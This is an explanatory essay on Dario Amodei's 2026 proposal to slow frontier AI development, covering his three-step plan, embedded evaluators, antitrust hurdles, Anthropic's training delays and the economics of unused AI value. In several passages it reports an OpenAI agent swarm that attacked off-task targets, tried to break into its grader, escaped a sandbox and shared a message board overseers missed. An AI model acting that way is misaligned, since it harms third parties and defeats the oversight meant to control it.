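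Progress could slow a great deal and still seem fast. The time horizons METR measures have been growing about tenfold a year. If they took twice as long to double, they would still more than triple each year. This is only an illustration, since the September essay did not give a figure for the slower pace.

The plan does not limit the use or sale of existing models. A sales team that uses Claude to draft emails could keep doing so, and could start using it to review deals, while Anthropic spent longer on the next model. The plan does include common safety standards, which might eventually change how companies offer existing models, but Amodei is concerned with more capable ones.

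His case for slowing down doesn't depend on unused economic value either. The benefits he describes at the start of the essay, such as cures for most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, would mostly come from future AI. He does think researchers can learn much more by studying current models, which he calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

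The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made the economic point on 14 September, the day before Amodei spoke at Dreamforce. In *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, Olson (2026) wrote that much of AI's remaining value, which she put at hundreds of billions of dollars, would come just from using the technology of the last two years.

### What changed his mind

According to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, Amodei thought in January 2026 that slowing AI down was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. He also thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when campaigners were already calling for one. Models then could not deceive people or attack computer systems to any significant degree, so researchers would have learned little about those dangers by studying them.

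Amodei changed his mind partly because of the speed of progress. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI models were doing more of the work of building their successors. He thinks companies must pursue this recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". METR later found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which supports his claim that AI is advancing faster.

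The other was an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills at the time. Amodei says a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to its task, sacrificed some of its members to help the group succeed, and tried to break into the program grading it.

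The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that is just as misaligned but more capable could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

The attack is better evidence of poor supervision than of how soon a catastrophe could happen. Mowshowitz writes that during training, OpenAI's models had access for months to what amounted to a shared message board, and that the company noticed only after the hack. Closer monitoring might have caught this without any slowdown. But companies need time to find and fix such gaps, and they have less time if a much stronger model arrives every few months.

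Amodei also warned that people could misuse AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and that it could seriously disrupt the economy. He thinks commercial competition makes all of these risks worse.

### The three steps

Amodei divided his plan into three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

| Step | Who acts | What they would do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each frontier AI company | Give an outside team access much like an employee's | Anthropic committed to this at once and asked governments to require it of its competitors |
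| Democratic coordination | AI companies in democracies | Agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress | Some forms are legally difficult and need government support |
| Global coordination | The United States and other democracies | Seek agreement with authoritarian governments | Only as far as possible, given how hard it is to verify compliance |

The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. This would make a promise to slow down easier to verify, but it would not slow anything by itself. In September, Anthropic had committed to this closer oversight but not yet to improving its models more slowly. The limits on progress come under democratic coordination, which Anthropic cannot carry out alone and for which Amodei set no date.

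### The resignation and the open letter

A few days before the essay appeared, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before 2030. According to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the company, replied that Coxon was right and put the probability above 10 percent within ten years. Olson reported that the day after publishing the essay, Amodei said in television interviews that he agreed with Coxon's views.

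The resignation may have affected when Amodei published, but he had already supported the general idea. He, several other Anthropic co-founders and some OpenAI employees had signed an open letter about pacing frontier AI development, which Mowshowitz describes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. When Anthropic endorsed the letter, it said its research on recursive self-improvement pointed to a need for tools to pace development deliberately. The letter was about being able to slow down if necessary, whereas Amodei said in the essay that the time to slow down had come.

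### The problem of competition law

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that limit competition. If Anthropic alone spends two more months testing a model, it risks losing customers to OpenAI. If the two companies both agree to wait, neither takes that risk, and their customers wait longer for a better product. The agreement might make everyone safer, but it would also look like the kind the law is meant to prevent.

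Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let AI companies discuss safety. The leaders of three other AI companies endorsed the essay within hours, according to Trent: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. On 18 September, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

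Several executives can praise the same essay without agreeing to do anything. Still, the lawsuit shows why a company might hesitate to join talks about limiting progress without some government protection.

Critics of the waiver suspect that the companies want it for other reasons. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and proposed a way to organise safety talks in the meantime. The case for a waiver is stronger for limits on the rate of progress than for safety research, because companies can publish that research for everyone to use.

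### What he said at Dreamforce

At Dreamforce, Benioff asked Amodei about the state of the AI industry. Amodei asked the audience to imagine running a carmaker that believes it has the best safety record in the industry. A competitor then has a safety incident, perhaps because of faulty brakes. According to Netzwoche, Amodei thought it more responsible for the carmaker to examine its own record first, improve its practices and spend more on safety than to give in to the temptation to say that its cars are safe and the competitor's are not. It should then bring the industry together to set standards for everyone, and finally add an international component.

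Amodei did not name the competitor, but the comparison fits OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face. He had written in his essay that every frontier AI company should act as if the attack had happened to it. He told Benioff that the carmaker's response was essentially the essay's three-step plan, and that Anthropic had already committed to its part.

Amodei gave Benioff a milder version of the plan. He spoke of transparency, investment and standards but left out the slower pace, though the essay says in bold type that companies must slow down. A carmaker can fix its brakes and keep designing faster cars at the same pace, but Amodei's worry in the essay was closer to cars getting faster more quickly than engineers can improve the brakes. Kelly does report that Amodei wanted the industry to talk candidly about development timelines, so he did not avoid the subject of pace altogether.

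LeMagIT's *Dreamforce 2026* (2026) went further and reported that the AI leaders at the conference had unanimously rejected a slowdown, with Amodei leaving "une petite porte ouverte" (a small door open). That fits his tone on stage, but he had not dropped the idea. He referred the audience to the essay and returned to the subject at greater length in November.

### Whether the plan is too weak

Olson argued that if Amodei really agreed with Coxon, he would stop Anthropic's most advanced research, especially on agents that can create their own successors. She found the essay vague about coordination and thought that embedded auditors would only postpone the problem. Researchers say they can develop such agents safely in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the internet, but OpenAI's agents had already escaped from one. She also pointed out that in 1974 biologists called a voluntary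 moratorium on some gene-splicing experiments because they feared the hazards.

The essay's best answer is that more time helps only if researchers have something to study, and now they do. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if companies spend it on alignment. A complete stop would end development of the models he expects to teach researchers the most. He argues that if careful companies don't build AI, either the world will lose its benefits or authoritarian powers will control it.

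This is a reasonable argument against stopping all AI development, but a weaker one against Olson's proposal. Anthropic could stop using AI to develop more capable AI and still study its current models. It might fall behind its competitors, which is a serious drawback if Anthropic is more careful than they are, but believing that it is requires trusting Anthropic's view of itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

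Other critics suspect that the plan serves Anthropic's interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. He remarks that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". The leading company does have the most to gain if everyone slows down, but the same proposal could also be good for safety. A better test is whether Anthropic accepts limits that go against its own interests.

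### What Anthropic has done about evaluators

Anthropic began carrying out its part of the plan within about a month. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

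*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic provided six METR researchers with company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic gave up any right to veto what METR publishes, but kept the right to remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers the removals justified.

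Karpf had predicted that such evaluators would be weak. Amodei compared them with the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf pointed out that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it. He expected evaluators on much lower salaries to apply for jobs at the company they were checking. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially, but that would not stop them from wanting a job there.

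METR's first report after the announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gave both sides some support. It disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. For this report, Anthropic could remove anything not already public, a broader right than the one it had described in October. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

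METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing but have to trust METR about what the missing evidence shows. Anthropic's reason for the removals is consistent with wanting the industry to slow down, but a company would also have commercial reasons to keep the same information from competitors.

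### New models and the measures of November

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Its September commitment was to admit evaluators and did not limit new models, so the releases did not break it. But customers could see little sign of a slowdown.

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced Anthropic's first measures that directly delay its own progress. He said the company had put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay.

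Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models, though it can use the model for safety research during that time. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving over 100 more. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, which detect attempts to use a model for harm. Amodei called these measures experiments rather than permanent commitments.

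The 14-day wait restricts what Anthropic does with a new model in its own research, but customers could in principle use the model from the first day. The pause in releases keeps a finished model from most customers but doesn't prevent Anthropic from developing a better one. Of the three measures, only the delay in pretraining slows the development of the next model.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At the recent rate of progress, time horizons grow by about 30 percent in six weeks, so the delay is not trivial for Anthropic. But the delay slows the frontier only if competitors don't overtake Anthropic in the meantime.

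The new measures would gain little time compared with the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. Even if every 14-day wait delayed progress by a full 14 days, it would take 26 models to gain a year. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that if six more generations of Claude led to an AI that nobody could stop, the waits would postpone it by 84 days. He thinks Anthropic should stop developing such AI, whatever its competitors do.

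Amodei wants a law that would make the whole industry wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait. On the same generous assumption, waiting on four to six models would be enough to gain a year.

The law would also require risk assessments and embedded evaluators. The government or licensed testers could stop a company from releasing a model or from training one internally. Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had complied with the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with him on both points, though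 he considers Anthropic's own standards badly inadequate.

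## Whether unused value makes a slowdown less costly

Amodei's percentage and his call for a slowdown combine into a simple argument. If people get only a small part of the value of the AI they already have, they could gain much more from it even while new models arrive more slowly. Step by step:

1. Existing models could produce far more value than people now get from them.
2. A slowdown in model improvement leaves people free to keep using existing models and to learn to use them better.
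3. So the benefits of AI can keep growing while models improve more slowly.

If that is right, a slowdown costs less than it would if people already got most of what AI can offer.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because people may never use the value available to them. The sales team that uses Claude only for emails could carry on like that for years. The argument also assumes that adoption will keep growing without much better models. And it needs the unused value to be large in absolute terms, which a low percentage doesn't show, because the total could be small. If Amodei and the surveyed executives are both right, full use of today's models would add only 3 to 6 percent to productivity. That would be worth having, but it would do little to make up for losing much stronger AI.

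How companies and governments carry out a slowdown would determine whether it affects existing models. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains of pacing that "no one knows what that means" and expects its supporters to promise benefits that would never appear. If common safety standards also covered models already on sale, an AI company might have to restrict or withdraw them, which would reduce the use that the argument relies on.

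### Whether Amodei made the argument himself

Amodei seems to have drawn at least part of this inference on stage. A report by the Chinese financial news outlet 金融界, *AI巨头吵翻了！黄仁勋：AI不需要新法律* (2026), quotes him as saying that slowing frontier research does not mean freezing the technology. In the next sentence he says that even at AI's present level, companies and society have found only 5 to 10 percent of its potential value. *"AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법*, by the Korean journalist 정 (2026), gives the reasoning more explicitly, saying that development and diffusion can both continue because people use so little of the value. The two reports are so alike that they may share a source, and neither gives his English words.

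In a longer Chinese account, 虎嗅网's *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026), Amodei was answering a different question. Benioff had asked what the managers in the hall and watching online should do now. Amodei gave the percentage, then an example from Anthropic. Its chief business officer, Paul, follows the company's sales by asking Claude instead of reading dashboards. He asks for the week's ten largest deals and the ten Anthropic is most likely to lose, then asks what the stalled deals have in common and how to rescue them. Amodei argued that models could already do this, but few organisations understood how it worked and had built it into their routines. In this version he is giving advice about adoption, and the slowdown is only context.

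Both versions could be accurate if he moved from one subject to the other. Either way, he concluded only that slower progress does not mean an end to new benefits. He does not say in any of these reports that unused value is a reason to slow down, or that little would be lost by doing so. His September essay argues from safety, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Urges Slower Frontier AI as Adoption Outpaces Earnings Gains* (2026) notes that he did not present slower development as a way to raise corporate earnings.

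Others have gone further. The article on 虎嗅网 presents the idea that businesses' returns from AI need not rise and fall with the speed of technical progress as central to Amodei's position, but that is the writer's interpretation. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, thinks the call for pacing may be sincere but would also help the leading AI companies strategically by giving them time to reduce the overhangs that advancing models create. Venkatesh Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, makes a case for pacing to people who want AI to move fast, under the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The full argument, including its claim about cost, is therefore reconstructed from what Amodei and these writers have said.

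### What a slowdown would cost

The value people get from AI is the realised share multiplied by the potential value. Suppose the potential value is 100 units today and the realised share is 7.5 percent, the middle of Amodei's range, so people get 7.5 units. The table shows what they would get a year later. All the numbers are invented.

| Model improvement over the year | Potential value | Value if the share rises to 15% | Value if the share stays at 7.5% |
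|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Slower | 150 | 22.5 | 11.25 |
| Fast | 200 | 30 | 15 |

If the share of AI's potential value that people get doubles in a year, they end the year with twice as much value if models are frozen, three times as much if potential value rises by half, and four times as much if it doubles. If a slowdown means that potential value rises by half instead of doubling, people get 7.5 units less that year, a reduction of a quarter, but still end the year with three times what they started with.

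The low share makes the loss smaller in units but not in proportion. If people already obtained 80 percent of potential value, the same slowdown would leave them with 120 units instead of 160, a loss of 40 units, which is also a quarter. So the argument can support the claim that people would lose little value from a slowdown now compared with what they would lose in an economy that used AI fully, but not the claim that they would hardly notice the difference.

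The loss also grows as people get better at using AI. If adoption continued until the share reached 60 percent, and models were still 50 units behind where they would have been without the slowdown, the loss would be 30 units a year instead of 7.5. A slowdown therefore loses the least value if it happens early, provided that models later catch up.

It is optimistic to assume that the realised share doubles in a year, since it has probably been falling. The last column may be closer to recent experience than the one before it. In the last column, all the growth comes from better models, so a freeze would stop it completely.

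### Better models may be what makes adoption easier

The calculation treats the share and the potential value as independent, but better models can raise both. At Dreamforce, Huang told businesses that if an AI tool did only 80 percent of what they had hoped, they should try again in a few weeks because it would be much better by then (金融界 reports the remark in Chinese). A furniture retailer whose agent makes slightly too many mistakes with refunds may only need the next model, which might also connect itself to the order system and save the retailer months of work.

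In the example, suppose the share reaches 15 percent only if models improve fast, and 12 percent if they improve more slowly. People then get 18 units under the slowdown instead of 22.5, so they lose 12 units to it instead of 7.5. They still get more than double what they had at the start.

Some evidence suggests that better models don't do this work by themselves. EconoTimes describes a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, carried out in May and June 2026. In a year of rapid technical progress, the share who said their organisation was scaling up AI rose from 38 to 44 percent, but the share who saw a positive effect on earnings stayed at about 37 percent. Nearly three quarters of the most successful organisations had substantially redesigned how they worked, compared with about a quarter of the rest. The survey can't establish that the redesign caused the success. Earnings are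 also an imperfect measure of value, and 80 percent of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive.

Rapid improvement can delay adoption. If the retailer spends three months testing an agent and a better model comes out in the fourth, it has to decide whether to test again, and it may prefer to wait until new models come out less often. AI companies could also use a slower period to make existing models easier to install and operate. The net effect of a slowdown probably differs between firms. Waiting longer for better models hurts a firm a lot if its agent is nearly reliable enough, but very little if it hasn't yet connected its data.

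### Some benefits need stronger models

Amodei's percentage leaves out future models, so it gives no reason to think a slowdown wouldn't delay the benefits he cares about most, such as cures for major diseases. Today's models would probably not deliver those however well people used them. Amodei also takes the harm of delay seriously. He writes in the September essay that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure just a few years later. The value that sales teams have yet to get from Claude would do little to help a patient in that position.

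One reply is that inventing a cure may not be the slowest step. The blogger saanyaojha, in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, attributes to Amodei himself the point that if AI speeds up drug discovery, the bottleneck may shift to approval. New treatments still have to pass through clinical trials, regulators, insurers and hospitals before patients benefit.

Slow trials and approvals make an AI slowdown less harmful only if drugs are already waiting for trials. Suppose a drug takes two years to discover and eight to test and approve. If slower AI progress adds a year to discovery, patients get the drug after eleven years instead of ten, and the long approval process offsets none of the delay. But suppose hospitals can run trials for 20 new drugs a year and researchers already have 40 good candidates. A stronger model that produces 80 candidates would help researchers choose better ones, but it wouldn't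 increase the number of new drugs. In that case, governments would help patients more by expanding trials than by hurrying the next model.

There are surely some cures of each kind, so a slowdown would delay some benefits that existing models cannot provide. Amodei has to justify that delay with his safety argument. If unsafe AI development could cause a catastrophe, patients also need it to be prevented, and it may be reasonable to accept a cure that arrives a year or two late.

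### AI companies pay for their work by selling new models

An AI company spends heavily on training a model and earns the money back by charging people to use it. If it releases new models less often, rivals may match its old ones and force down its prices. Huang said at Dreamforce that the share of open-source models, which anyone can download and run, had risen from 30 to 70 percent over the past year, though 金融界 does not explain what the share is of. If cheap open models keep improving while the leading companies wait, those companies could lose income they also need for safety research.

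AI companies can also earn income from unused value by selling more of what existing models already do. Albergotti (2026) suggests in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race for the biggest and most capable models "may not be the best sales pitch".

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a slowdown that would work this way. AI companies would disclose how they use their computing power, an independent auditor would check the figures, and the companies would then move computing power away from research into more capable models. In their example, a company cuts that research from 64 to 19 percent of its computing power and raises the share used to serve customers from 19 to 51 percent, or about 2.7 times as much as before. The share for safety and other research that does not advance capabilities rises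 from 4 to 11 percent.

This makes the argument from unused value much more concrete, because the slowdown itself provides the means for wider use. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) by about a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough, and that governments should therefore use it to prepare stricter controls.

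More computing power for customers is useful only if they want it. About 20 percent of respondents to the McKinsey survey said that operating costs limited their use of AI, and a larger supply could bring those costs down. But more computing power would do little for the retailer that is held back because it hasn't written down its refund rules. The extra income would also arrive gradually, as customers reorganise, and the company may have promised its investors faster growth.

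### Competitors may not slow down

If Anthropic slowed down alone, its customers could buy better models elsewhere. The world would lose very little value but also gain very little safety, and Anthropic would bear most of the loss. The amount of unused value affects how much the world would lose from a slowdown, not whether the slowdown would improve safety.

Within the United States, competitors are at least talking. OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said on the day of the keynote that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been talking privately about safety for weeks. According to 虎嗅网, they had begun to discuss a permanent industry safety body. Ingham (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations*, reports that Cohere, another AI company, objected to the idea of the leading companies setting joint standards.

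China is harder to bring into an agreement, though a slowdown in the United States might slow Chinese companies as well. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that Chinese developers would have weaker American models to distil, or train their own models to imitate using the American models' outputs, and less advanced algorithms and models to steal. This would slow China only to the extent that it depends on American work.

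*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) finds that the United States could manage a slowdown because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China and can use it to run more AI workers throughout the economy. If so, wider use of models is itself a national advantage, and a country that slows its research can still build on that advantage by drawing on the models' unused value. Parrack also considers the risks that China pools its computing power when American companies can't, that export controls on chips fail, and that the United States loses its lead by accident.

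These are good reasons to think that the United States could slow down carefully without losing its lead to China. They are weaker for a long slowdown, because a ninefold advantage in computing power depends on export controls that a later government could relax.

### Wider use of existing models does harm too

Wider use of AI can also do harm. Fraudsters and hackers can learn to use existing models better, and a slowdown in developing new models doesn't stop them. Altman warned at Dreamforce that automated cyberattacks were close, and that open-source models would match the dangerous abilities of frontier models sooner than people thought.

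Jobs are a particular problem for Amodei because his forecast relies on slow adoption to limit the disruption. In a January 2026 essay, he predicted that AI would match people's abilities in every field within two years. According to Fortune (2026), he expected it to displace only half of entry-level knowledge workers within five years, because it would take time to spread. If businesses follow his advice at Dreamforce and hurry to capture the other 90 to 95 percent of the value, they remove some of the protection that slow adoption provides.

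Employers expect some of this disruption. In the McKinsey survey, 14 percent of respondents whose organisations used AI said it had reduced their workforce over the past year, and 39 percent of respondents expected a reduction over the next year. But Huang called fears of mass job losses complete nonsense, according to 凤凰网, and expects AI to create jobs and increase the use of software.

These harms are a reason to subtract their damage from the value of wider use, and to address it with other policies, such as better cybersecurity and help for displaced workers. They are a weak reason to keep improving models quickly, because more capable models would increase both kinds of harm. A slowdown gives governments and employers more time to respond to existing models, though they may not use it. saanyaojha describes the worst outcome as one where risks build up quickly but benefits do not, and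 argues that speeding up beneficial uses deserves as much attention as slowing dangerous capabilities.

### Huang's case against a slowdown

Later in the keynote, Huang rejected any general slowdown. "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations," he said (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). He regards safety as an engineering problem, in which a company builds a test environment, pushes its system to the limit and keeps fixing it until it works. If the company still isn't confident the product is safe, he said, "then don't release it."

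In his view, this lets each company slow down when its own product requires it, while the industry runs "as fast as you can". Companies have a reason to slow down because customers avoid products that fail, and existing commercial and product liability law punishes those who sell them. He therefore thinks the industry does not have to choose between speed and safety.

This is sensible advice for most products. If a retailer's agent keeps giving wrong refunds, the retailer notices and buys a different one. But the attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing its agents, so a decision not to release them would not have prevented it. Hugging Face also wasn't a customer that could switch to another product. Market forces work less well when the people harmed never chose the product, and they can't undo a catastrophe.

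Huang's company, Nvidia, supplies the chips that AI developers use, so he has an obvious interest in a fast-growing industry. But a slowdown would not clearly hurt Nvidia, because serving customers also takes chips, and Larsen and Dean's plan would keep the same chips in use for different work. Huang said that AI's output of text and other content had grown about 25-fold in a year, and some of that growth could continue without better models.

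Huang could accept Amodei's 5 to 10 percent and still reject the slowdown. He could argue that with so much value unused, businesses should adopt AI faster, as he urged at Dreamforce, and developers should keep improving it to increase its potential value. In the table of invented numbers, the bottom row, where models improve fast, gives people the most value whether or not the share rises, so the percentage alone is no reason to choose a row above it.

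Benioff takes a similar position. He wants customers to adopt AI quickly, and he told ABC7 San Francisco that "we already have regulations around the models". He later said that AI companies could set their own pace but must be accountable.

Only the danger can justify a slowdown. In the example, a slowdown that loses 7.5 units of value is worthwhile if it prevents, on average, more than 7.5 units of harm. Amodei fears that misaligned agents could soon cause a catastrophe, so the loss looks small to him. Huang thinks that people have exaggerated such warnings, so he sees no reason to accept even a small loss. They could disagree about the slowdown even if they agreed on how much of AI's value goes unused.

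### Altman's support and his reservations

Altman's position is somewhere between those two. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, he wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reports that he also promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI.

On stage with Benioff three days later, he said he was disappointed to hear some companies suggest that they would slow down or act responsibly only if their competitors did, according to a Chinese-language report by 虎嗅网. The public might well ask whether such a company would behave badly as soon as a competitor did. He thinks a company has a duty to build safely whatever others do, which implies some confidence that it can.

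He acknowledged that this had not always gone well. He called the Hugging Face attack a wake-up call and said it was entirely reasonable for the public to fear that people could lose control of AI and that a few companies could gain too much power. In the same conversation he described a coming stage in which AI works in the background and acts before anyone asks it to. LeMagIT counts him, with Huang and Benioff, among the leaders who prefer self-regulation to legal limits.

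Altman's criticism applies only in part to Amodei, who had committed Anthropic to using outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. But Amodei made limits on the rate of progress depend on coordination. Altman's principle that every company should be safe by its own efforts doesn't settle what a company should do about those limits, because someone still has to decide how fast is safe, and OpenAI's own judgement had recently failed.

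### Whether the two statements contradict each other

Karpf (2026) comes closest to accusing Amodei of inconsistency, though he was writing about the September essay and not about the 5 to 10 percent. In his newsletter piece *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he sets Amodei's warnings beside the fact that Anthropic was preparing to go public, had just made a profit for two quarters in a row and was talking of a $30 trillion market for its products. He adds that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". This criticism of Amodei's motives gives outsiders a good reason to want independent checks on Anthropic, but it doesn't show that any two of Amodei's claims conflict.

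The claims are compatible because one concerns how fast AI is developed and the other how fast it is adopted. Developers could be improving AI faster than they can make it safe while most of the value of existing models goes unused. Someone who believes both could reasonably ask developers to slow down and users to do more with the models they already have.

Faster adoption could also speed up the progress that Amodei wants to slow. If businesses follow his advice and use Claude much more, Anthropic earns more money, which it can spend on training stronger models. Companies could avoid this by accepting a limit on research, such as the cap that Larsen and Dean propose, or by putting the extra income into safety. But Anthropic's measures so far do not include a limit on how much of its new revenue it may spend on making models more capable.
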